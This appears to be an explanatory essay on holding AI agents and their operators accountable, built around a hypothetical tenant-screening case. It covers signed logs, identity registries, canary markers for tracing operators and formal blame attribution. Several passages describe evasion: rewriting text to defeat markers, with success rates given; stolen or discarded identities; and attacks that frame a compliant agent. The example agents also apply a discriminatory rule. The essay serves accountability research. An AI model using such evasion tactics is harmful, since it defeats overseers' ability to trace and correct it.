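Good evidence is detailed, and in the housing case the details are people's incomes, addresses and rental histories. Testing whether acceptance rates differ between ethnic groups also requires holding data on ethnicity. Privacy may well be one of the values the participants have agreed to protect, so a record that helps prove one violation can cause another. *AuthGuard-R* notes that its log protects the integrity of records but does not by itself keep them confidential. It recommends encrypting sensitive fields, restricting access by role and keeping only what an investigation would need.

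Sealing hashes instead of records helps keep the data private, but short pieces of data can still be guessed. Anyone can hash every postcode in a country and compare the results with the sealed hash, so the keeper must mix a secret random value into short data before hashing it.

*aiAuthZ* uses crypto-erasure to reconcile deletion with a log that nobody may alter. The log stores personal data in encrypted form, and the chain covers only fingerprints of the content and the decisions made. After the retention period, the system clears the encrypted data and adds an entry recording the deletion. An auditor can still verify the chain and prove that a decision took place and what it was. Du and Chen propose much the same for Audita.

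This protects the log's integrity better than the applicant's case. After erasure, she could still prove that B rejected an application at 10:02, but the input would be gone, so nobody could rerun the decision with a different postcode. In Han's terms, the verdict would change from "supported" to "unknown". A firm that expects a claim therefore has an incentive to favour short retention periods on privacy grounds. The obvious safeguard is to suspend erasure as soon as someone disputes a decision, and to give the applicant a copy of her record and its inclusion proof on the day of the rejection.

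PeerReview's witnesses raise a related difficulty because they need a node's inputs to replay its log. The software can substitute a hash for any part of a message that the node never examines. But a screening agent does examine the sensitive part, so a witness would see it too. An independent auditor would therefore be a better witness than a rival firm.

### A signature on a false statement

A record can be false even if every mechanism above works and nobody ever alters or removes anything. B could sign its rejection at 10:02 with the false reason "low income", and the keepers would still co-sign the root a minute later. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Its log is in perfect order, and replaying the log doesn't expose the false reading, because the reading is an input. Detecting it requires other weather stations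 in the area or a satellite image.

A valid signature also doesn't reveal what anybody understood or intended. An entry in Zhao's log showing that a user confirmed an email is evidence only that someone confirmed it under that user's account. A thief with a stolen key produces signatures as valid as the owner's, so Du and Chen have to assume that nobody steals one. Their citations have a similar limit, because an agent can decide to act harmfully whenever a particular innocent agent sends it a message, and then truthfully cite that message. In 600 simulated incidents, attackers used such tricks to make an agent that had followed every rule a real cause of the harm, and every message passed verification.

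Sealed records make lying riskier because B's firm has to commit to a reason before it knows which evidence will come to light, and it cannot change that reason later because B has signed it. If the applicant's sealed application gives an income of 3,400 euros a month and the landlord's published minimum is 3,000, the records show that "low income" is false. If B had instead given "incomplete references", with no stated standard for what counts as complete, the investigator would have nothing to check the reason against. They would have to rerun the decision with another postcode, or look at how B treated other applicants whose references were no better.

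## Tracing an agent to someone who can answer for it

Suppose the records prove that B rejected the applicant because of her postcode. B is a program, so no court can order it to pay her 12,000 euros. She needs a principal with a legal name, an address where she can serve a claim, and enough money or insurance to pay it. Finding one has been easy in the housing case so far, because everyone knows which firm runs which agent. On an open listings site, B might instead appear as "QuickScreen", with only an email address to identify who runs it.

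### Where the chain breaks

Responsibility for an agent's action often runs through several parties. Nian and colleagues describe a typical chain from a user to an agent, then to a skill (a package of instructions the agent loads), a tool and an outside service. In a fuller version of the housing case, a manager at P's firm asks P to let the flats, and P passes the screening to B. B calls an address-checking tool made by another company, and the tool looks up the postcode in an outside database.

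An investigator who starts at the database would find a request from the tool maker's account. The tool maker's log would show an access key belonging to B's firm. B's log would show the call to the tool, but an ordinary log might well omit that P had asked for the screening, and only P's log would lead to the manager. Signing the logs doesn't fix this. The signed and chained records that Nian and colleagues tested identified the immediate executor and its session, but not the full chain of delegation.

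The way agents log in makes this worse. OAuth 2.0, a common standard, lets a person give one online service access to their account at another, as when a calendar reads an itinerary from an airline. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, argues that OAuth assumes human users. An agent that uses it unchanged either reuses its user's credential, so its actions look like the user's, or relies on a fixed key with overly broad permissions. If one agent delegates to a second, which delegates to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service along the way verify the chain back to a person, according to the review.

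Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how much of the chain survives. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain, from the agent that acted back to the originating principal. Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties recovered per action, counting from the agent that acted and stopping at the first gap:

- AC = actions with a fully recovered chain ÷ all relevant actions
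- ACD = sum of the recovered chain lengths ÷ all relevant actions

Leaving out the tool and the database, the housing case has three relevant actions. The last two columns each assume one missing link.

| Action | Full chain | Parties in chain | Recovered without the link from B to P | Recovered without the link from P to its firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's instruction | P, P's firm | 2 | 2 | 1 |
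| B's rejection | B, P, P's firm | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C's rejection | C, P, P's firm | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **AC** | | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| **ACD** | | 8/3 ≈ 2.67 | 6/3 = 2 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |

If the record linking B's rejection to P's instruction is lost, two of the three chains are still complete. If the link between P and its firm is lost, the average depth falls only a little further, but completeness drops to zero and no chain reaches anyone who could pay. Completeness is therefore the better measure for reparation. A system that always recovered four parties in a five-party chain would have a high depth of 4 but be useless to a claimant. Nian and colleagues also make completeness a condition of auditability and use depth only as a diagnostic.

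Both measures require knowing the true chain, which an experimenter does but a court does not. They also assume that each chain ends at one principal. B followed P's instruction but also works for its own firm, which the table leaves out. When several parties jointly produce an outcome, Nian and colleagues suggest replacing the chain with a network of who influenced whom. In the housing case, that network would include all three firms.

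### Registering identity in advance

One way to preserve the chain is to make agents carry proof of who sent them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for confirming who a user is. A person logs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there, and signs a delegation credential that refers to the person's login credential and to one describing the agent. The delegation credential can also state what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to revoke it. A service that receives the credential checks all of this before it grants access.

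If P had to present such a credential with its instruction, B's firm could keep a copy, so the link from P to the manager would no longer depend on P's log. The credential might also show whether the manager had authorised P to set screening criteria.

How much this helps the applicant depends on what the login is tied to. South and colleagues allow the link to a person to be anything from an email account to a more robust digital identity, and an email account may not identify anyone. The credential also proves only that someone gave permission and, as Nian and colleagues point out, covers the moment of authorisation but not everything the agent did afterwards. For longer chains of delegation, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes credentials that represent each step and a procedure for validating them.

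Public registries, by contrast, need no central identity provider. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three registries on a blockchain: one for agents' identities, one for feedback about them and one for independent checks of their work. Each identity is a digital certificate that points to a file describing the agent and its services. Under *ERC-8004*, whoever holds the certificate owns the agent and can transfer it.

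The registry went live in January 2026 and had 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026). The current version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 530,266 on sixteen blockchains by 1 September, from 321,100 addresses. But anyone may register, and Xiong and colleagues found a valid description that declared at least one service for only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. On Ethereum, 53% had never supplied a description.

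Even a working entry identifies a wallet address, not a legal name, and the first holder may not be the operator. Xiong and colleagues found an account associated with one platform, Nookplot, that had received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should link an operator, a software version, the authority to spend from a wallet, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. Of these, the applicant most needs to know the operator. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, still lists agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure.

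### Planting a marker and searching the vendor's logs

Many agents call a language model hosted by an outside vendor, which keeps logs linked to an account. The vendor cannot see the harm an agent causes, and the victim who sees it cannot see the account. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies connected their separate investigations.

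Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose to close this gap with markers, which they call canaries:

1. An authority acting for the victim, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive marker in something the agent will read.
2. It notes when the agent read it and sends the marker and a narrow time window to the vendors.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions active in that window and ranks those that match.
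4. The vendor warns or suspends the account, or passes its details on for investigation or legal process.

The simplest marker is an unusual string, such as a made-up reference code in a support message. It works only if the string reaches the model unchanged. An operator who wants to avoid detection can have a program rewrite all incoming text, so Chocron and colleagues also use markers based on meaning, such as a caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a web page. Each of these is common on its own, so the authority secretly picks several from a longer list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain enough of them.

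Any long stretch of text that the agent read can also serve as a marker if it is unique within the window. The applicant's application might work, provided the vendor still had the log and somebody knew roughly when "QuickScreen" read it. The search would lead to the account of B's firm, but linking the instruction to P's firm would require another trace or B's own records.

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on 200,000 synthetic conversations, on web pages from a public archive, and on an agent that tried to solve fifteen hacking challenges. When operators made no attempt to hide, searching for exact strings recovered every code planted in a conversation or in a server's response. The main risk was that ordinary processing would remove the string before the search. When a language model extracted the content of web pages, the visible markers they report survived more than 60% of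 the time.

They planted five meaning-based markers per session and tested two kinds of evasion. One operator rephrased everything. Another knew the full list of possible markers, but not which ones the authority had picked, and rewrote every one it found.

| Setting | Matches required | Found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
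|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The worst failure was in conversations, where targeted rewriting hid four out of five marked sessions. Rewriting was less effective on web pages because they repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text, so changing one passage leaves the others intact.

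Chocron and colleagues argue that evasion is self-defeating because it destroys information the agent needs, and they have some evidence for this. With nine markers per conversation, targeted rewriting removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers, and the vendor still found 84.7% of marked sessions. But they did not measure the damage with five markers, where evasion worked best. More drastically, an operator could discard every session with enough possible markers. In the settings they report, this meant throwing away 84.0% of ordinary conversations and 45.9% of ordinary web pages.

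False matches may matter more than missed ones. If 10,000 sessions are active in the window, a false-match rate of 1.5% produces 150 innocent matches as well as the guilty one. Planting nine markers and requiring six of them for a match reduced the rate in conversations to 0.20%, but the vendor then found only 79.0% of marked sessions. Chocron and colleagues envisage searches over millions of sessions, and a rate of 0.20% would still produce 2,000 false matches per million. A second round with new markers would leave about four if errors in the two rounds were independent, but they may well not be, since a long and varied session is likely to match repeatedly. The search therefore produces leads, and a court would need further evidence before holding anyone liable.

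The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions, and none of the tests used a commercial vendor's live logs. The protocol requires another chance to reach the agent, or a good guess about where it will go next, because a marker that the agent never reads provides no evidence.

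### Downloaded models, stolen accounts and discarded names

An operator can avoid the vendor by running an open-weights model, whose trained parameters anyone may copy, on its own computers. This leaves no vendor log to search, and Chocron and colleagues exclude this case, though the protocol still applies if another company hosts the model. Registration works wherever the model runs, but only if the other party requires it. A listings site could turn away every agent without a valid delegation credential, but the victim of a break-in cannot, because the intruder never asks to be admitted.

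Neither method can identify a thief who uses a stolen account. A thief with the manager's login could sign a delegation credential that passes every check, and a marker would lead to the manager's account at the vendor, so both would point to the manager, who is also a victim. Both methods can still help stop the harm sooner, because expiry dates and revocation limit how long the thief can use a credential, and a successful trace lets the vendor suspend the account. Finding the thief takes ordinary investigation of payments, network addresses and other records. Until then, the account holder risks being held liable for someone else's conduct, so a match should shift suspicion to the holder but not settle liability.

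The third way to escape is to abandon an identity once it has a bad record. In an open registry, an operator can register again from a new address or buy an established identity from its owner. Markers help a little more because they don't depend on the name the agent uses, but each search finds only the account behind one interaction. If an operator opens a new account for every fraud, the frauds will look like the work of different people unless the vendor connects the accounts through something harder to replace, such as a verified identity document.

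### What cheap identities cost newcomers

Changing identity to escape a bad record also harms people who never do it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large population of players who meet at random, occasionally make mistakes and can change their identities. A player who has cheated can return under a new identity, so nobody can tell a returning cheat from an honest newcomer.

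Cooperation can survive in this model if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning they accept poor treatment from established players until they build a good record. Cheats have to go through this again every time they return, so cheating stops being worthwhile. If an operator can gain 500 euros by cheating once and then changing its name, the dues must cost at least 500 euros. If 100 operators join and 95 are honest, the honest ones together bear at least 47,500 euros in dues because nobody can tell them from the other five.

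Friedman and Resnick prove that, in their model, no stable pattern of behaviour can sustain significantly more cooperation than making newcomers pay dues, although trusting them until they misbehave would be nicer. The dilemma over a new agent's initial trust score therefore has no good solution as long as creating an identity takes almost no money or effort.

The remedy is to make identities harder to replace. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a seminar presentation of the argument, lists charging for identifiers and having participants commit to a single one. A fee would deter cheats from returning under a new identity, but would also exclude honest operators with little money. A commitment avoids the fee, but somebody must then ensure that each participant gets only one identifier.

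Dues also work only if a good record is hard to fake. In the ERC-8004 registries, Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulating a reputation at 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Depending on the blockchain, they flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as part of coordinated groups of fake identities. A returning cheat can therefore cheaply buy the good record that an honest newcomer has to earn.

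### Privacy and conditional disclosure

Tying every agent to a legal name could stop people from changing identities, but it would also remove the protection that anonymity provides. In *Online anonymity*, Moore (2021) gives the example of somebody from a repressive religious community who wants to talk about their sexuality. An agent that asked questions under that person's legal name could expose them, just as a signed comment would. If every agent presented its user's identity to every service, the identity provider could also assemble a detailed record of each user's life.

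One reply is that a durable identity need not be a real name. Moore (2018) distinguishes durability (how hard it is for people to acquire and change identities) from connectedness (whether what they say in different settings is linked). Friedman and Resnick's problem comes from a lack of durability, so a pseudonym that its holder cannot replace would solve much of it without revealing who the holder is. Moore also reports that stable pseudonyms produced more civil online discussion than real names did, though this finding is about people's comments and may not apply to agents.

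Another reply is to disclose less. South and colleagues describe credentials that let a user or an agent reveal only the facts a service needs. P could prove that an identified person had authorised it to let flats, without revealing the person's name. This protects privacy during ordinary business, but the applicant would still have nobody to sue after a violation.

Conditional disclosure is meant to give her a name when she needs one. A trusted keeper holds the link between the pseudonym and the legal name, and releases it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order based on evidence of a violation. The marker protocol works similarly. Operators do not have to identify themselves to everyone their agents meet, the vendor runs the search internally, and the authority receives nothing from unrelated sessions. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authorised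 parties, log those requests, and review each match before acting on it.

These safeguards address only part of the objection. The vendor still has to keep logs of what people's agents read, linked to their accounts, and a search by meaning examines every session in the time window. A government could plant a marker to identify a critic as easily as a fraudster. The protocol also keeps requests secret from the operator, which makes sense during an investigation but prevents a wrongly matched account holder from objecting early. It would reduce these risks if someone independent decided whether the vendor should release a name, and if the account holder were told afterwards.

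Some principals also have a much weaker case for anonymity than others. A person whose agent asks about a sensitive subject has a strong claim to a pseudonym, with their identity disclosed only on proof of serious harm. A firm that screens tenants for money has almost no such claim, and a listings site could require the firm's legal name and proof of insurance before letting its agent handle applications.

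## Causation and shared responsibility among agents

Even with sound records and the names of all three firms, the applicant still has to connect each agent's act to her loss. The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose B had not rejected her and everything else had stayed the same. C would still have rejected her and she would still have lost the flat, so B's rejection fails the test. C's rejection fails for the same reason, so under the test neither rejection counts as a cause of her loss.

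P is a cause of the applicant's loss under the but-for test. She met all the other conditions, so B and C would both have accepted her without P's instruction to apply the postcode rule. But this result depends on the two rejections having a common source. If the managers of B's and C's firms had each thought of the rule independently, her loss would have no cause under the test, although each firm had done enough to bring it about.

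Chockler and Halpern give the example in *Responsibility and Blame* of a candidate who won an election by 11 votes to 0. Changing any one vote would not have changed the result, but he won only because people voted for him.

### Actual causation

To deal with such cases, Chockler and Halpern use a definition of actual causation by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Actual causation concerns what caused one particular event, as opposed to what tends to cause events of that kind. The investigator starts with a causal model, which lists the relevant events and shows how each depends on the others. In the housing case, with 1 for "happened" and 0 for "did not happen", the model is:

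- P = 1 (P sends the instruction)
- B = P and C = P (each screening agent rejects her if P has sent the instruction)
- L = 1 if B = 1 or C = 1 (she loses the flat if either agent rejects her)

To test whether B's rejection caused the applicant to lose the flat, the investigator may first change other parts of the model, for example by assuming that C accepts her. She then loses the flat if B rejects her and gets it if B accepts her, which is enough to make B's rejection a cause of her actual loss. The same reasoning makes C's rejection a cause.

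This freedom needs a limit, because investigators could otherwise blame almost anything by imagining strange enough circumstances. If B still rejects her, she must lose the flat even under the imagined change. She must still lose it if investigators also restore any of the events between the rejection and the loss to what they actually were. A cause must also contain nothing unnecessary, so "B rejected her and it was raining" does not qualify.

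Lawyers use a similar idea, the NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. B's rejection was sufficient on its own, so it counts as a cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the two approaches. Du and Chen prove that both approaches yield the same causes in the kind of model their experiments use.

### From causes to degrees

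Calling all three acts causes leaves out an obvious difference between them, since P could have saved the flat alone and neither B nor C could. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of responsibility:

degree = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the act becomes decisive. An act that is not a cause has degree 0.

| Act | Changes needed first (k) | Degree |
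|---|---|---|
| A majority vote in a 6–5 election | 0 | 1 |
| A vote in an 11–0 election | 5 | 1/6 |
| A vote in a 1,001–0 election | 500 | 1/501 |
| P's instruction | 0 | 1 |
| B's or C's rejection | 1 | 1/2 |

In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before one voter's switch would reverse it. In the housing case, C has to accept the applicant before B's decision matters.

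Audita uses a later version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, which lets the investigator hold other events fixed only as they actually happened. B's rejection alone is therefore not a cause, because C also rejected her. The two rejections together are the cause, and the degree of responsibility for each is 1 divided by the sum of the number of events in the cause and the number held fixed, which is 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2, as before.

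An agent's degree of responsibility falls as more agents do the same thing. If ten screening agents all reject the applicant, each has a degree of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers want low degrees, because a system in which every component has a degree of 1/3 can survive two failures. In a dispute, however, a firm could use the same property to reduce each agent's responsibility by running more agents. Du and Chen prove that an author cannot lower its degree by splitting one command into several messages, but their proof covers only messages that take effect together. If B's firm had used two agents and both had rejected her, those two agents and C would each have a degree of 1/3. An investigator can prevent this by treating the firm as a single actor whose one decision controls both agents, which restores its degree to 1/2.

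The formula also leaves out the size of each contribution. In a variant of one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and either load alone would break it. Each person's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting each act, so that the degree becomes the act's weight divided by the combined weight of the act and the changes it needs. The first person's degree is then 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

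Computing degrees can take a long time because a program may have to check every combination of acts. In Du and Chen's tests, an exact answer took 0.92 seconds with 8 interacting acts and 62.1 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each extra act. If that growth continued, 30 acts would take about 47 days.

### Dividing one total

The three degrees in the housing case add up to 2. They can total more than 1 because each measures how close one act came to being decisive, and several acts can be fully decisive at once. If it takes two stones to break a window, each thrower has a degree of 1. But an insurer that multiplied the applicant's loss of 12,000 euros by each degree would collect 24,000 euros in total.

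Dividing a fixed total requires a different method. The best known is the Shapley value, which economists devised to share the gains from cooperation. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) apply it to blame in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*. In the housing case, the investigator lists every order in which the agents could switch to proper conduct (P by withholding its instruction, B and C by ignoring it). In each order, the agent whose switch saves the flat gets the credit.

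| Order of switching | Agent whose switch saves the flat |
|---|---|
| P, B, C | P |
| P, C, B | P |
| B, P, C | P |
| C, P, B | P |
| B, C, P | C |
| C, B, P | B |

P gets four of the six orders, and B and C get one each, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. P's share of the 12,000 euros is therefore 8,000, and B and C have 2,000 each, though a court need not require payment in these proportions.

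The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets three conditions, which Friedenberg and Halpern take from game theory. The shares must add up to the blame of the whole group. Renaming the agents must not change their shares. If an agent contributes at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one situation as in another, its share in the first situation must be at least as large as in the second. The first condition is the easiest to dispute. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared some collective wrongs to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, so nobody can say how much each one contributes.

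*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several rules for dividing blame among cooperating agents that act repeatedly. In the paper, "blame" means a share of the gap between the best possible performance and the actual one, regardless of what the agents knew. In the housing case, with the loss counted as 1, three of these rules compare with the degrees as follows.

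| Method | P | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |

Marginal contribution measures how much an agent could have improved the outcome by acting differently alone, so here it gives the same result as the but-for test and has the same flaw. The Banzhaf index considers every group of other agents that might already have switched, and measures how often one more switch saves the flat. P's switch does so in three of four cases and B's in one of four. The total for all three agents is 5/4, which illustrates Triantafyllou and colleagues' finding that the index can assign more blame than there is loss.

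The Shapley value can provably discourage good conduct. Suppose two delivery robots earn 10 euros if both use a new depot, 1 euro if both use the old one, and nothing if they use different depots. The second robot insists on the old depot. If the first uses the new one anyway, the team earns 10 euros less than it could have, and the first robot's Shapley share of that shortfall is 0.5 euros. If the first robot also uses the old depot, the team earns 1 euro more, but the first robot's share rises to 4.5 euros. This is because neither robot can now increase the team's earnings alone, so they split the remaining shortfall of 9 euros equally.

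Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this and never assigns too much blame, but the rule leaves some of the loss unexplained. They also want no agent to receive more blame merely because the investigator is unsure how it behaves. In their simulations, the rules that assigned more total blame were typically less robust to this uncertainty.

Their rules concern average performance, but the applicant is complaining about a single rejection. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) addresses specific events in a sequence of decisions made by agents that each see only part of the situation. For her claim, the degree of responsibility is useful for showing that an agent's act contributed at all, and the Shapley value is useful for proposing a split among the agents shown to have contributed.

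### A halt that never came

So far every cause has been something an agent did. Now suppose the listings site runs a monitor, M, which must halt the letting process when acceptance rates for different ethnic groups differ by more than two percentage points. The gap has been five points for a week and M has done nothing. If M had halted the process, a person would have reviewed the application and accepted it.

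The investigator can add the missing halt to the model as a separate event, so that the applicant loses the flat if B or C rejects her and M does not halt the process. M's omission has a degree of 1 because a halt alone would have prevented the loss. The other degrees stay the same, but the Shapley shares become 5/12 each for P and M and 1/12 each for B and C. P's share falls from 2/3 to 5/12, although its conduct has not changed, because M could also have prevented the loss alone.

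An account of causation that includes omissions must limit which ones count. Otherwise it would include the landlord's neighbour, who could also have stopped the process by calling the police, and thousands of other people. Du and Chen count an omission only if a registered duty required the missing act. Halpern reviews a more general refinement that considers what is normal. Both approaches exclude the neighbour, but Du and Chen's also excludes M's omission if nobody registered M's duty.

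Du and Chen classify 11 of the 42 robot accidents they collected from public records as the omission of a required safeguard. None of the 42 had more than one sufficient cause. Where several things had gone wrong, all of them were necessary for the accident. The problem of B and C may therefore be rare among factory robots, though it is probably more common among programs that screen the same person in parallel.

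### A rejection that came too late

Suppose instead that C is slow. B rejects the applicant at 10:02, P lets the flat to someone else at 10:05, and C's rejection arrives at 10:20. Under the but-for test, B's rejection still doesn't count as a cause, because without it P would have waited for C, which would have rejected her. This is called preemption, because B's rejection took effect before C's could.

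Chockler and Halpern discuss a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle and Suzy's stone hits it first. A model that records only the throws gives each of them a degree of responsibility of 1/2. A better model also records whether each stone hit the bottle. The investigator can then hold fixed that Billy's stone did not hit it, remove Suzy's throw, and find that the bottle survives, so Suzy's degree is 1 and Billy's is 0. Similarly, a housing model that records which rejections took effect gives B a degree of 1 and C a degree of 0.

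This answer relies on a slightly odd scenario in which Billy throws perfectly, Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy's stone still misses. Chockler and Halpern accept that an investigator may want to exclude such scenarios. Billy's degree of responsibility then stays at 0, but Suzy's becomes 1/2, because Billy's throw must be removed before hers is decisive.

Before computing any degrees, Audita discards preempted commands, those whose intended effect never reached the outcome. This requires a record of what the commands did as well as what the agents said. Du and Chen simulated pairs of incidents with identical transcripts, in which a second harmful command took effect in one incident but not in the other, because the machine was already locked out. In the housing case, the useful evidence would be that P's message at 10:05 cited only B's rejection.

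C then bears no causal responsibility because it was slow, even though it treated the applicant exactly as B did. Many people would find that unfair, and Chockler and Halpern think Billy would probably be held partly responsible under standard American legal practice. C can still be held accountable for breaking the norm about postcodes, even if its degree of responsibility for the loss is 0.

### What an agent could have known

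Causal responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. Each marksman's degree of blame is his expected degree of responsibility, given what he believed before he fired. If each believes that all ten are equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

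Suppose B's firm thought there was a 50% chance that C would accept the applicant. B's degree of responsibility for the rejection would be 1 if C accepted her and 1/2 if C rejected her, so its degree of blame is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75. This is higher than its actual responsibility of 1/2 because B's firm took a substantial risk that its agent's decision would decide the outcome.

The degree of blame depends on which beliefs the investigator uses. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's blame is 0 given what he believed, but high given what he would have believed after reading the literature and testing the patient. B's firm may likewise say that it did not know the postcodes tracked ethnicity. The applicant would reply that anyone who compared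 the list with census figures would have known. Judging blame by what a check would have shown suits software better, because it is easier to establish what an operator could have checked than what a program believes.

Friedenberg and Halpern add the cost of acting differently. For a single agent, they start from an earlier formula:

blameworthiness = (fall in the probability of harm if the agent had acted differently) × (N − extra cost of doing so) / N

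The investigator chooses N, which must be larger than any of the costs, to set how much the costs matter. The formula fails for groups in the same way as the but-for test. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, 100 fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each has almost no effect on the probability that the fish die out and receives almost no blame, even though together they wipe out the fish.

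One way to divide blame among agents is to ask what each possible group could have achieved by coordinating, and how difficult that would have been, and then to divide the whole group's blame using the Shapley value. For example, if no two fishermen in a group share a language, coordination is very difficult, so the group's blame is low.

In the housing case, suppose N is 10,000 euros, P could have withheld its instruction for free, and B's and C's firms would have had to spend 6,000 euros to discover that they had the same list and agree to ignore it. The blameworthiness of B and C as a pair then falls from 1 to (10,000 − 6,000)/10,000 = 0.4. P's share rises from 0.67 to 0.87, and B's and C's shares each fall from 0.17 to 0.07. These figures are only as reliable as the estimate of 6,000 euros, which both firms have an interest in exaggerating.

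Under the stricter condition in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov, 2018), a group is to blame for an outcome only if the group could have prevented it, knew that it could, and knew how. If neither B's firm nor C's firm knew about the other's list, the two firms might not be to blame even as a pair.

### Culpability

Audita's reports keep causation apart from wrongdoing by using four headings from the law of negligence. Duty covers the obligations that applied to the agent, breach covers the ones it violated, causation covers its degree of responsibility, and harm covers the damage. The system finds an agent culpable only if it breached a duty and its degree is above 0. In the housing case and its two variants, this gives:

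| Agent | Degree | Breach of a duty? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | No, if the norm binds only screening agents | Involved, not culpable |
| B | 1/2 | Yes | Culpable |
| C, on time | 1/2 | Yes | Culpable |
| C, too late | 0 | Yes | In breach, but not a cause |
| M, which failed to halt the process | 1 | Yes | Culpable |

The combination protects agents that merely happened to be involved. If P had sent its list through a messaging agent, that agent would also have a degree of 1, because B and C would not have received the list without it. But Audita would mark it as a conduit that passed on a message faithfully, and would not find it culpable.

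The result for P is much harder to accept, because P escapes blame despite having the highest degree and the largest Shapley share. The list of duties often matters as much as the facts. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that every verdict should include the standard used to reach it.

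### Framing a compliant agent

An attacker can exploit the fact that an agent can be involved in a harm without being culpable for it. Suppose an independent pricing agent, V, sends P a suggested rent every morning. P's firm programs P to send the postcode list only if V's message has arrived, and to cite that message. Without V's message there would have been no list and no rejections, so V has a degree of responsibility of 1.

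Du and Chen describe a subtler attack, set in a simulated factory. One robot sends an ordinary, permitted route and another breaks the speed limit, which leads to a collision. The attacker had declared a plan to send a second vehicle through the same corridor, which would have made a collision inevitable whatever the first robot did. By not sending that vehicle, the attacker makes the collision depend on the first robot's route. Following the plan would not have prevented the collision, so the attacker did not cause it, and a search for its causes would never find the attacker.

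Audita detects this framing by looking for what made the innocent robot's act decisive. It reruns the incident with the attacker following the declared plan. If the innocent robot's act is no longer decisive, Audita issues a certificate that names the attacker and grades its part in the framing.

Du and Chen ran the two attacks in 600 simulated incidents. In every incident, the victim's involvement rose to 1, but Audita identified the attacker and did not find the victim culpable. They then tried to use the certificate to incriminate an innocent agent whose departure from its plan had been harmless and permitted. In 330 attempts, Audita never found that agent culpable and always identified the real attacker.

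These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Audita finds an agent culpable only if that agent's own signed conduct contains a breach, so an agent that complied with its duties cannot be culpable by definition. Du and Chen say they derived the attacks from their theorems. The tests therefore show that the software does what the theory predicts, but not how well it would handle attacks that other people devised. The certificate can also change depending on which plan is declared for comparison.

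### The limit of an audit confined to the record

Du and Chen also prove that if an agent is "guilty" whenever its wrong output caused the harm, no auditor limited to the record can clear all compliant conduct and still catch all guilty conduct. Suppose B has to estimate applicants' incomes from their bank statements by a prescribed method. It follows the method exactly, but estimates 2,700 euros for an applicant who earns 3,400 and rejects her for low income. The auditor would have to clear B because it complied and condemn it because its wrong output caused the harm. The same conflict arises wherever compliant agents can make honest mistakes that cause harm.

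This part of the argument does not really depend on the record. Someone who knew the applicant's true income would face the same choice, because the conflict comes from treating whoever makes a harmful mistake as guilty. Du and Chen accept that, under the ordinary idea of negligence, clearing whoever made an honest mistake is the right result.

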